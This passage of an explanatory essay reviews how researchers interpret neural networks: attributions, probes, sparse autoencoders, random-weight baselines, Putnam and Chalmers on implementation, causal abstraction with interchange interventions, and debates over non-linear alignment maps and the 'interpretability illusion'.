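Instability, where a small change in the input produces a very different explanation, is harder to classify. The output of min(x, 1) is 0.99 at x = 0.99 and 1 at x = 1.01, but the gradient drops from 1 to 0. Similarly, attackers can alter an image too slightly for people to notice, so that a network's prediction barely changes but its saliency map changes greatly. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign of non-identifiability, because two very different maps explain the same output equally well. That is reasonable if the maps are meant to explain only the output. But if they are meant to show slopes, both may be correct, because the slopes differ at the two points. Readers then need to know that the slopes change nearby, which they can't tell from the method's name. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for researchers sensibly includes a measure of stability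 and a test of faithfulness as well as a statement of the choices.

In other cases, the reader still has to work out what the score means for her after the choice is stated. Someone who knows that the three models' scores are relative to a baseline of 0 won't wrongly conclude that raising x raises the output, but she still doesn't know what raising x would do. A refused loan applicant might learn that her income has a Shapley value of −0.3, with inputs varied independently and the training data as the baseline. She can't infer from this whether a higher income would help. A statistician could see that, but the applicant probably could not, and seeing it wouldn't answer her question.

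Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the question and running the network many times to answer it. The applicant would run copies of her application with different incomes. Someone still has to choose which incomes to try and whether to change her savings too, but these choices are part of her question, and she is well placed to make them. The number of combinations grows quickly as more inputs change together, so this approach is better for answering a few specific questions than for ranking everything in her application.

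## What it is for a network to represent a concept

Attribution scores describe how a network's output depends on its input, but not what happens in between. Researchers usually describe that part by saying that certain activations represent something, for example that some activations in the shop's model represent the watch as leaking. Such a claim has two parts. The vehicle is whatever does the representing, such as one unit or a pattern across many, and the content is what it represents, such as leaking. A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other, but Williams and colleagues point out that people use the word "feature" for both.

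These claims also vary in strength. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for an activation pattern to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that showing that a network depends on a component doesn't show what the component does. This makes four claims, in rough order of strength:

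| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People can read the property off the activations | A probe predicts the property on new examples |
| The network uses it | Changing that information changes later activations or the output |
| It plays a specified role | The changes are the ones this role predicts, and other things stay the same |
| It can be wrong | There is a reason to count some cases as errors, and those errors help explain wrong outputs |

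### Reading a property off the activations

The simplest probe is a weighted sum with a cut-off. Suppose researchers want to know whether one layer of a language model carries information about whether a film review is positive. They run the model on several hundred labelled reviews and save the layer's activations, a₁ to aₙ, for each one. They then look for weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b that make the score

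w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

positive for the positive reviews and negative for the others. Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on reviews they held back. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout, so only the probe learns.

In the small network, the score h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 is positive in exactly the two rows where the inputs differ, so a linear probe on the hidden units can detect perfectly whether they differ. When they do differ, no probe can recover which input was on, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden activations.

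*Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training examples as well as on the model. A linear probe applied directly to x₁ and x₂ cannot separate the rows where they differ from the rows where they match, but a probe with two hidden units can, since the small network is itself such a probe. A flexible probe may therefore succeed by computing the property itself, from values that the network never combined.

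### From readable to used

Suppose the small network has a third hidden unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), with an output weight of 0. In the four rows, h₃ is 1 only when the first input is on and the second is off, so a probe can read off that combination with perfect accuracy. But overwriting h₃ never changes the output, because its output weight is 0.

The same gap occurs in real systems. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that language models encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they were trained on. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise the object.

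To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and look for an effect. In one method, iterative null space projection, they train a linear probe to detect the information, delete the direction the probe relies on from the activations, and repeat this until no linear probe works. If the model then does worse at its task, it seems to have been using the information. Harding argues that this method can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of honesty and formality, which researchers can't distinguish if the honest answers in their data are also the formal ones. Deleting the direction would then remove both. Researchers can avoid this by including honest informal answers and dishonest formal ones in the data.

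As with activation patching, replacing information usually gives more convincing evidence than deleting it. If researchers change the activations from "singular" to "plural" and the model switches from "is" to "are", the change in the output matches the proposed content. But pushing activations in some direction can control a behaviour even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. Joshi and colleagues make this point about steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it more likely to refuse requests, for example. A steering vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. The case that it represents the proposed concept is stronger if it works on new kinds of prompt and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

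### What a component does

The earlier ablation showed that the small network depends on h₂. When each input is either 0 or 1, h₂ could be a yes-or-no signal that both inputs are on, or it could measure how far their sum exceeds 1. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, a yes-or-no signal would still be 0 or 1, but h₂ is 0.5, the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component is supposed to perform, then working out which later quantities should change after an intervention, when they should change, and which should stay the same. They illustrate the need for this with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops a finch singing, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the finch recovers its song. Silencing the region seems to disrupt other circuits that receive signals from it, so the immediate loss of song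 is poor evidence that the region produces the song.

The steps from readable to used and from used to role are two of Hu and colleagues' five principles for inferring mechanisms. The other three are:

- **Treat the object of study as a hypothesis.** A method that looks at single units will describe single units, even if the information is spread over many. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what task an animal was doing after they excluded every neuron that was selective for it. But single units are sometimes the right object, since changing certain units in image networks has the effect that their labels suggest.
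- **Find out how the roles depend on each other.** Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of one motor area show activity that predicts it. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. So either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.
- **Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the object of study.** During training, the units that carry out a task can change while the overall algorithm remains fairly constant. An explanation that names particular units would then be too specific.

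Hu and colleagues add a principle that underlies all five, which is that every inference depends on how researchers made their measurements. They don't expect one study to follow the whole sequence.

### How an activation could be wrong

Suppose a unit in an image network activates for dogs and sometimes for foxes at dusk. We could say it represents dogs and is wrong about the foxes, or that it represents "dog, or fox at dusk" and is never wrong. Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with it.

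*Use and usability* (2026) describes someone wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal state depends on the visual stimulus as reliably as it would without the prisms, so it carries the same amount of information. Information alone therefore gives no reason to call the state a misrepresentation, so a better probe won't help identify one.

One family of theories appeals to function. On Ruth Millikan's account, a state's content depends on how systems of that kind evolved to use it to guide successful behaviour. Language models did not evolve biologically, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that functions need not depend only on evolution, and that a state's content also depends on how later parts of the system use it. If later layers use the unit to choose between breeds of dog, then responding to a fox at dusk is an error.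 There may be no error if they use it to decide whether an animal might chase chickens, since "dog or fox" is then a better description of what the unit represents.

Researchers could test the first of these readings on foxes that the network labels as terriers. If the unit is active in those cases, and lowering its activation stops the network from choosing a breed, the unit's error helps explain the wrong label. But they would first need good evidence about what the later layers do with the unit.

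*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close relatives of Harding's criteria about information and use but leaves out the one about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone, so the criterion isn't needed for deciding whether something is a representation. That seems right on that question, but saying *what* the unit represents still requires choosing between "dog" and "dog, or fox at dusk", and the choice determines which cases are errors.

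### Why one unit responds to many things

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason such units exist is that networks have more concepts to represent than they have units.

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can give each concept a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
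|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds to all three concepts, so no single label suits it. But a later layer can recover the concepts by multiplying the activations by each concept's direction and adding up the results. If only A is present, the score is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If A and B are both present, they each score 0.5 and C scores −1. In each case, the concepts with positive scores are the ones present. This method fails when all three occur together, because they cancel out and the activations are the same as if none were present. It works when few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences.

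This arrangement is called superposition. It concerns a whole layer, whereas polysemanticity concerns a single unit and can arise even when there are enough units. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, note that even units in a network with random weights may be polysemantic.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

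A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the directions when nobody knows them in advance. It takes a layer's activations a and does two calculations:

z = max(0, Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. The first calculation produces a strength for each item in a large dictionary. The second adds up the items' directions, which are the columns of D, in proportion to those strengths. Training reduces

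(squared distance between a and â) + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, rewards using few items. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths. Heap and colleagues mostly used k = 32 and a dictionary with 64 times as many items as the layer has activations. For a layer with 1,000 activations, the dictionary would have 64,000 items, of which 32 describe any one word.

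Nothing in this objective refers to concepts. In the two-unit layer, the activations for A and B together are 0.5 and 0.87. The autoencoder can reconstruct them from the items for A and B, each with a strength of 1, which adds 2λ to the penalty. But this point is also at distance 1 from the origin, so a single item for "A and B" could reconstruct it with a strength of 1, adding only λ. If A and B often occur together and the dictionary has room, training favours the combined item. As Joshi and colleagues warn, sparsity is a useful preference but doesn't guarantee that the items match concepts.

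Researchers still have to label the items. They usually show a language model the passages in which an item is most active, ask for a description, and test it on other passages. Heap and colleagues relied most on a test in which a language model reads the description and judges whether the words marked in each example are the ones that activated the item. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gets 0.5.

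### Comparing trained networks with random ones

A probe's accuracy or a label's score needs a standard of comparison. Guessing is the obvious one, but it is a low standard. The alternative is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a significance test. They run the method on the trained network and on B randomised versions of it, then calculate

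p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 randomised networks do at least as well, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold if none do as well, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

They tried the test on three probing tasks. The first was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT, a language model from 2018. They averaged each layer's activations over the text, trained linear probes on 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 random reinitialisations of the model. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random versions. The later layers showed an upward trend relative to the random ones, so a larger experiment might detect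 a difference.

The second task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT's activations on 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier studies, and only those layers did significantly better than the randomised networks.

For the third task, they trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. This time they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word or word fragment at the network's input. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The difference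 was reliable even though it was small, reaching about 25 standard deviations by the last layer, because the random networks' scores barely vary.

Heap and colleagues made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. They randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights in several ways, with and without keeping the trained embeddings. In many settings, the descriptions of items from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. An earlier study of single-layer models had also found a clear difference between random and trained models.

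### Why random layers contain readable information

The input already has structure, and random layers preserve much of it. Suppose a layer has arbitrary weights and computes

y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂

y₂ = 3x₁ − x₂

The layer has learned nothing, but y₁ + 2y₂ = 7x₁, so a probe can recover x₁ exactly. The probe still works if the layer turns negative values into 0, as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, because y₁ + 2y₂ is then 7 whenever x₁ is 1 and at most 2 whenever x₁ is 0.

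In a randomly initialised BERT, "awful" gets a random list of numbers, but the same list every time. The average over a review therefore depends on whether "awful" is in it, and the probe can learn from the labels that this pattern goes with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

Superposition survives in the same way. If activations are a sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying them by a random table of weights gives a sum of the same few directions, each transformed by that table, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers can make activations look sparser than the inputs, but they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

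One of their controls is evidence for the role of the input. They took a trained model and gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it occurred, so "awful" never had the same numbers twice. The scores for the item descriptions fell to near chance, even though the rest of the model kept its trained weights.

### Scrambling the labels instead

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and scramble the properties they try to read from it. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained linear models and small networks to predict properties of words from their BERT embeddings. The properties came from three collections of what people associate with words or how they rate them. The researchers then assigned the properties to words at random and repeated the analysis. They also estimated a ceiling for each case by predicting the properties from themselves.

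| Collection | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Scores for McRae and Buchanan measure how well the ten most strongly predicted properties match the listed ones, and scores for Binder are rank correlations. Every score for shuffled properties is less than half the score for the real ones, so the figures don't support Abdelhalim and colleagues' claim that the shuffled properties scored nearly as well. The figures do show that a score can be well above 0 without any meaningful connection between words and properties, and that a reader needs to know the ceiling is 0.27 to interpret a score of 0.25.

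In another control, the study replaced each word's correct category with a random one, so that "dog" might be labelled a kind of tool, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The study concludes that the method is insensitive to meaning. But the words' other properties stayed the same, so a large drop was unlikely. The result is better evidence that an overall score can hide a failure on the one kind of property a researcher cares about, which here was abstraction.

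### What a trained network adds

Despite these results, probes and autoencoders can find something real. Information about sentiment is present in both the trained and the random BERT. The comparison measures how much of that information training added, not whether it is present or whether the network uses it. A trained network can make good use of information that was already in its input. Méloux and colleagues similarly say that the layers that failed their test may contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but that much of it was available from the individual words.

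There is also good evidence that training adds structure. The middle layers of BERT and the last layers of Pythia-160m did beat their random counterparts. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each autoencoder item. In random models, items tended to respond to one word or a few, with little change from layer to layer. In trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The usual scores did not reflect this difference because a description such as "active on the word *awful*" is easy to verify. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features. They cite a study of chess in which autoencoders recovered meaningful structure much better from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond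 to any one symbol in the record of a game, so random layers have less to pass on from the input.

Researchers therefore need to choose a comparison that suits their claim. Randomising every weight shows what training contributed overall. Randomising every weight except the trained embeddings shows what the later layers' training contributed. Shuffling the labels shows how well the probe does when the labels are unrelated to the network's activations.

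Published claims often go beyond their evidence. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and sorted the claims and the methods behind them into three levels: what correlates with what, what changes when researchers intervene, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In 53.5% of cases, the wording implied a higher level than the method could support. Typical examples were saying that a model "encodes" a property after training a probe, or writing about "the circuit" after finding one that works.

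That figure is uncertain. Language models did the sorting, with some human checking, and the models agreed only moderately with each other. Joshi and colleagues also put "encodes" and "represents" at the highest level, although many researchers use these words to mean only that a probe succeeded. When they excluded cases that rested only on this wording, the figure fell to 47%. Even if every author meant the weaker claim, readers from outside the field could easily infer the stronger one.

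Méloux and colleagues' results on place names support the claim that coordinates are easier to read off the last layers of Pythia-160m than off random layers with the same embeddings. Before claiming that the model uses those coordinates, someone would have to alter them, for example by changing Lyon's coordinates to Oslo's, and check whether the model then places Lyon closer to Stockholm than to Marseille.

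## What it is for a network to carry out an algorithm

Suppose researchers changed Lyon's coordinates inside Pythia-160m, and the model then placed Lyon closer to Stockholm than to Marseille. This would be good evidence that the model uses the coordinates, but the researchers still wouldn't know how. The model might calculate two distances and compare them, or it might only check which city is closer in latitude. To claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a rule that matches the network's internal states to the algorithm's states. If they may choose any rule they like, the claim becomes true of almost anything, as philosophers found when they asked which computations a rock performs.

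### A rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1988, and Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through it in detail. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example has no inputs and simply alternates between states A and B. The argument needs three premises:

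1. A physical system implements an automaton during some period if there is a mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states under which the physical changes follow the automaton's rules.
2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.
3. Any collection of physical states, however varied, can count as one state of the automaton.

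Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and call its states in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇. By the second premise, none of these states overlap. By the third, A can stand for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind means implementing the right automaton, since a rock would then have a mind too. John Searle similarly argued that his wall implements WordStar, an early word processor, under some interpretation. If they were right, saying that a network adds a and b first would be no more informative than saying the same of a rock.

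### What the system would have done

Chalmers allows the odd collections of states, because he sees no objective way to separate natural from unnatural ones. He objects that the first premise sets too weak a condition for implementation. An implementation has to follow the automaton's rules reliably, including in situations that never arise. If the weather had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have moved from A into a state that counts as neither A nor B. And if the automaton also has a rule that leads from C to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule, because C never came up.

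Putnam's mapping therefore matches only a trace, the sequence of states on one run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton over a limited time. Even if that is correct, a trace is of little use for explaining a network, because people want to know what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried.

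Chalmers goes on to show that requiring reliability doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which runs through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. A mapping can then use the clock to order the automaton's states, and different dial settings to cover the ones that never came up. With an endless clock, the rock reliably implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

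Automata with inputs are harder to imitate because they have to respond differently to different inputs, but a system that keeps a complete record of its inputs can imitate them. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number, and another runs a long test of whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second, because the record determines which state the prime tester would be in.

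Chalmers concludes that the states themselves need structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of parts, [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ], and the rules determine each part's next value from the parts' current values. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part has its own physical region and the rules hold for every combination of values. Putnam's mapping fails this requirement because it assigns one value to the whole rock.

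Chalmers admits that the definition has two weaknesses. A system could satisfy it by keeping a complete record of everything in every region. With three regions, the records would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer within 100 steps, so nobody will ever encounter such a system, but he thinks a good definition would exclude it. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since an ordinary computer can move a value around in its memory. But dropping the requirement would be worse, because an arbitrary mapping of the system's whole state could then determine the value of each part, and the structured automaton would be no harder to implement than an unstructured one.

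Neural networks make the second weakness pressing, because they often spread information over many units.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's reply into an experiment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats an algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables that each depend on others and can be set to different values. If a network implements the algorithm, changing the activations that correspond to a variable should have the same effect as changing the variable.

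Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which they use the algorithm to predict the exact result. Suppose the algorithm computes (a + b) + c by calculating S = a + b and then adding c. The base input is (1, 2, 3), and the source input is (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the network on the source input and save the activations that the alignment map assigns to S.
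2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. S is now 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the outputs. The network passes if it outputs 12.

Without the swap, the network should output 6 for the base input and 15 for the source, so 12 is a distinctive prediction.

A network can represent S across several units. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, p = a + b + 3c and q = a + b − c, and outputs their average. Neither unit equals S, but (p + 3q)/4 equals S and (p − q)/4 equals c. A linear alignment map can convert p and q into these two coordinates. The researcher replaces the coordinate for S, leaves the one for c unchanged, and converts back to p and q before the network continues.

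| Taken from the source run | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Unit p | 27 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Unit q | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| The coordinate for S | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Someone who swapped only single units would conclude that this network doesn't calculate a + b, although one linear combination of its units passes the test.

One pass is weak evidence, however. If the swapped activations had held b + c instead, the output would have been 1 + 11, which is also 12. A source input of (4, 5, 10) separates the two possibilities, because swapping a + b still gives 12 but swapping b + c gives 1 + 15 = 16. Researchers therefore run many interventions and report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

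IIA = interventions where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction / all interventions tested

If the outputs match in 900 of 1,000 interventions, the IIA is 90%. An IIA of 100% means the algorithm correctly predicts the network's behaviour under the interventions the researchers tried.

Nobody knows the right alignment map in advance for a large network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which learns the map from examples. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the map until the interventions produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure the IIA on examples they held back. The procedure is efficient, but it trains the map to pass the same kind of test researchers later use as evidence.

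### A map that always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect map exists under fairly weak conditions if researchers allow maps of any complexity. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs:** it is possible to put the inputs in a numbered list, as with texts and digital images.
- **No lost information:** different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
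- **Reachable outputs:** at every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- **Enough room:** the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- **Correct answers:** the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task counts as an abstraction of the network, with an IIA of 100%. The interventions must use values that could arise from some input or from earlier interventions of the same kind.

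This includes algorithms that no one would seriously propose. For example, one algorithm calculates a + b + c by first finding d = a − 7b and then adding 8b + c. For the inputs used above, the source gives d = 4 − 35 = −31, and swapping this into the base calculation gives −31 + 16 + 3 = −12. If a network that adds three numbers meets the assumptions, there is a map under which it passes this test too, even if nothing in the network resembles a − 7b.

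The proof builds the map one layer at a time, roughly as follows:

1. Describe the layer's activations with new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the complete set of activations. This is possible because only countably many sets of activations can arise, and there are uncountably many real numbers.
2. Since no information about the input has been lost, each coordinate now determines the value of every variable the algorithm has calculated so far. Assign one coordinate to d.
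3. Swap that coordinate for the source's value. The new combination of coordinates will normally be one that no input produces, so the map can assign any unused activations to it.
4. Work out what the algorithm would output after this swap, and choose activations that make the network give that output. By the third assumption, there are some, and because a small change to them leaves the output the same, there are infinitely many to choose from.

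The network contributes very little to this result. The map already contains the algorithm's answer for every possible swap, and the later layers only convert the chosen activations into that answer.

The map also exploits both weaknesses that Chalmers identified. Its coordinates depend on the whole layer rather than on separate groups of units, and each one stores a complete record. In his example, the records had to grow at every step. Here, one coordinate can hold a record of any length because a real number has unlimited digits.

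The argument depends heavily on the assumption that no information is lost. This assumption doesn't hold for the network with units p and q, which has the same activations for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). Since b + c is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, no map of those units can recover it, and the network can't be described as adding b and c first. Sutter and colleagues think that language models typically keep the information. They prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly does so when its weights are random, provided that the computer doesn't round its numbers.

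Real computers round off numbers, and a map that exists may still be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether researchers would run into the problem in practice.

### Algorithms found in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested this by training maps of different complexity. The simplest maps use single units. Linear maps rotate or reflect the layer's coordinates. For non-linear maps, they used a second neural network that can be run backwards, and made it more powerful by adding layers or units.

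In one task, a small network receives four lists of numbers and has to determine whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. The trained network was right more than 99% of the time. When researchers tested for an algorithm that first checks both pairs, where the comparisons appeared to happen depended on the kind of map they used. With linear maps, the algorithm's IIA was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, from which a researcher might reasonably infer that the network had finished with the comparisons by then. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. With the most complex map, IIA was more than 80% even in an untrained version of the network.

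The other task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size.

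They also followed the largest model through training. It began to master the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA only in the fully trained model.

The untrained models don't solve the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. The results are also more worrying, because a researcher who used the eight-layer map and looked only at the trained model would report that it carries out the algorithm, even though random weights would have given practically the same score.

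The experiments fell short of the theorem for one algorithm, which begins by copying the first list of numbers. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the network retained the list but the non-linear map was too small to use it. So the danger grows with the power of the map, but a map that is too small can still miss an algorithm that the theorem allows.

### Which maps to allow

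The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which make researchers less likely to attribute the map's own calculations to the network. The remedy relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode information in directions, or sets of directions, among their activations. There is some reason to expect this, because each unit starts with a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore read a direction in one step.

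But the hypothesis may not be true of every variable a network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, which suggests that some information isn't encoded just by how far the activations lie in one direction. A linear map could miss a variable encoded in a more complicated way. Researchers also can't use linear maps to establish the hypothesis if the hypothesis is their only reason for trusting linear maps. Even linear maps sometimes got a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the names task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

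Another proposal is to allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones. The justification is similar, since a simple map has less capacity to carry out the algorithm itself. The complexity required also seems to reflect whether the model has learned the task. Before training, the largest Pythia model needed a more complex map to reach a perfect IIA on the names task, but as it learned the task, maps with only one or two layers became sufficient. Researchers could therefore report how complex a map has to be to reach a given IIA, instead of the IIA alone.

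Researchers would still have to decide how much accuracy must improve to justify an extra layer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide this, which is the dilemma in their title. Researchers who use probes never settled the same argument about complex probes.

A third option is to test the map on new data. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, because constructing it requires the right answer for every case in advance. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, the IIA was low. Testing on held-back examples with names that also occurred in training had not revealed the problem.

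This restriction has the best justification of the three. An algorithm that picks out the other person's name should work for any name, so the restriction follows from the algorithm itself and not from a hypothesis about how networks store information. It is also close to Chalmers's original requirement that an implementation follow the rules in cases that haven't occurred.

It doesn't fully replace the other two. A powerful map with enough training data could learn a general way to tell which person is giving, and would then pass with new names even if the network had learned nothing. Comparing the score with those of randomised networks would expose this, as it does with probes. A low score on new names is also ambiguous, because the researchers may have trained the map on too few names.

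### A pathway that is normally silent

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described what they called an "interpretability illusion", in which a swap makes the network use a pathway that plays no part in its normal operation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that description. Both sides discuss a network with one input, x, and three hidden units:

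h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input. It does so through h₃, because h₁ has no connection to the output and h₂ is 0 for every input. Now suppose a researcher swaps the average of h₁ and h₂ and leaves the difference between them unchanged:

1. With a base input of 1, the hidden units are 1, 0 and 1. With a source input of 5, they are 5, 0 and 5.
2. The average of h₁ and h₂ is 0.5 for the base and 2.5 for the source.
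3. Giving the base run an average of 2.5, while keeping the difference of 1, makes h₁ equal to 3 and h₂ equal to 2.
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had swapped the stored value of x.

This works for any pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But the swap used information from a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network carries x through h₁ and h₂.

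To detect such cases in real models, Makelov and colleagues split the swapped direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't. If swapping only the effective part has a much smaller effect than swapping the whole direction, they count the result as an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Swapping h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping just its effective part changes it only to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

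That figure depends on scaling. The effective part of the direction has a length of less than 1, so the formula that Wu and colleagues use moves the activations only a fifth of the way towards the source. After that part is rescaled to a length of 1, the same swap gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it, both for this direction and for the average of h₁ and h₂. In this network, then, the test either rejects both explanations or accepts both, depending on whether the effective part is rescaled.

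A simpler control does separate them. The researcher holds h₂ at 0, its only normal value. Swapping the average of h₁ and h₂ then leaves the output at 1, while swapping h₃ still changes it to 5.

Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, and that a good description of how a network represents something may include some of that variation. They regard the dormant pathway as a real part of the network's causal structure, which a good method should be able to discover, so they think it is wrong to call it an illusion.

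They are right that the swap shows how the network would respond if h₂ were active. But the researcher in the example wanted to know how the network normally copies its input, and the result is misleading about that. Makelov and colleagues' word fits the mistaken inference, if not the experiment itself. The disagreement is partly about which question an interchange intervention answers, and a high IIA doesn't settle that.

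The two sides also disagree about whether such cases occur in real models. Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on the same kind of task as the Juana and Kristi example, and looked for directions that encode which name comes first. In the model's MLP layers, which process each word position separately, swapping the directions they found gave an IIA of at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets about 92% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues think this means the search found nothing. Their own search in these layers also reached only about 4%, but they reached 70% in the model's main stream of activations, to which every layer adds its results.

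Makelov and colleagues used a more sensitive measure, the reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. One of their swaps reduced that preference by 46.7%. But a large reduction can leave the model's answer unchanged. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference roughly halves and the model still chooses the same name.

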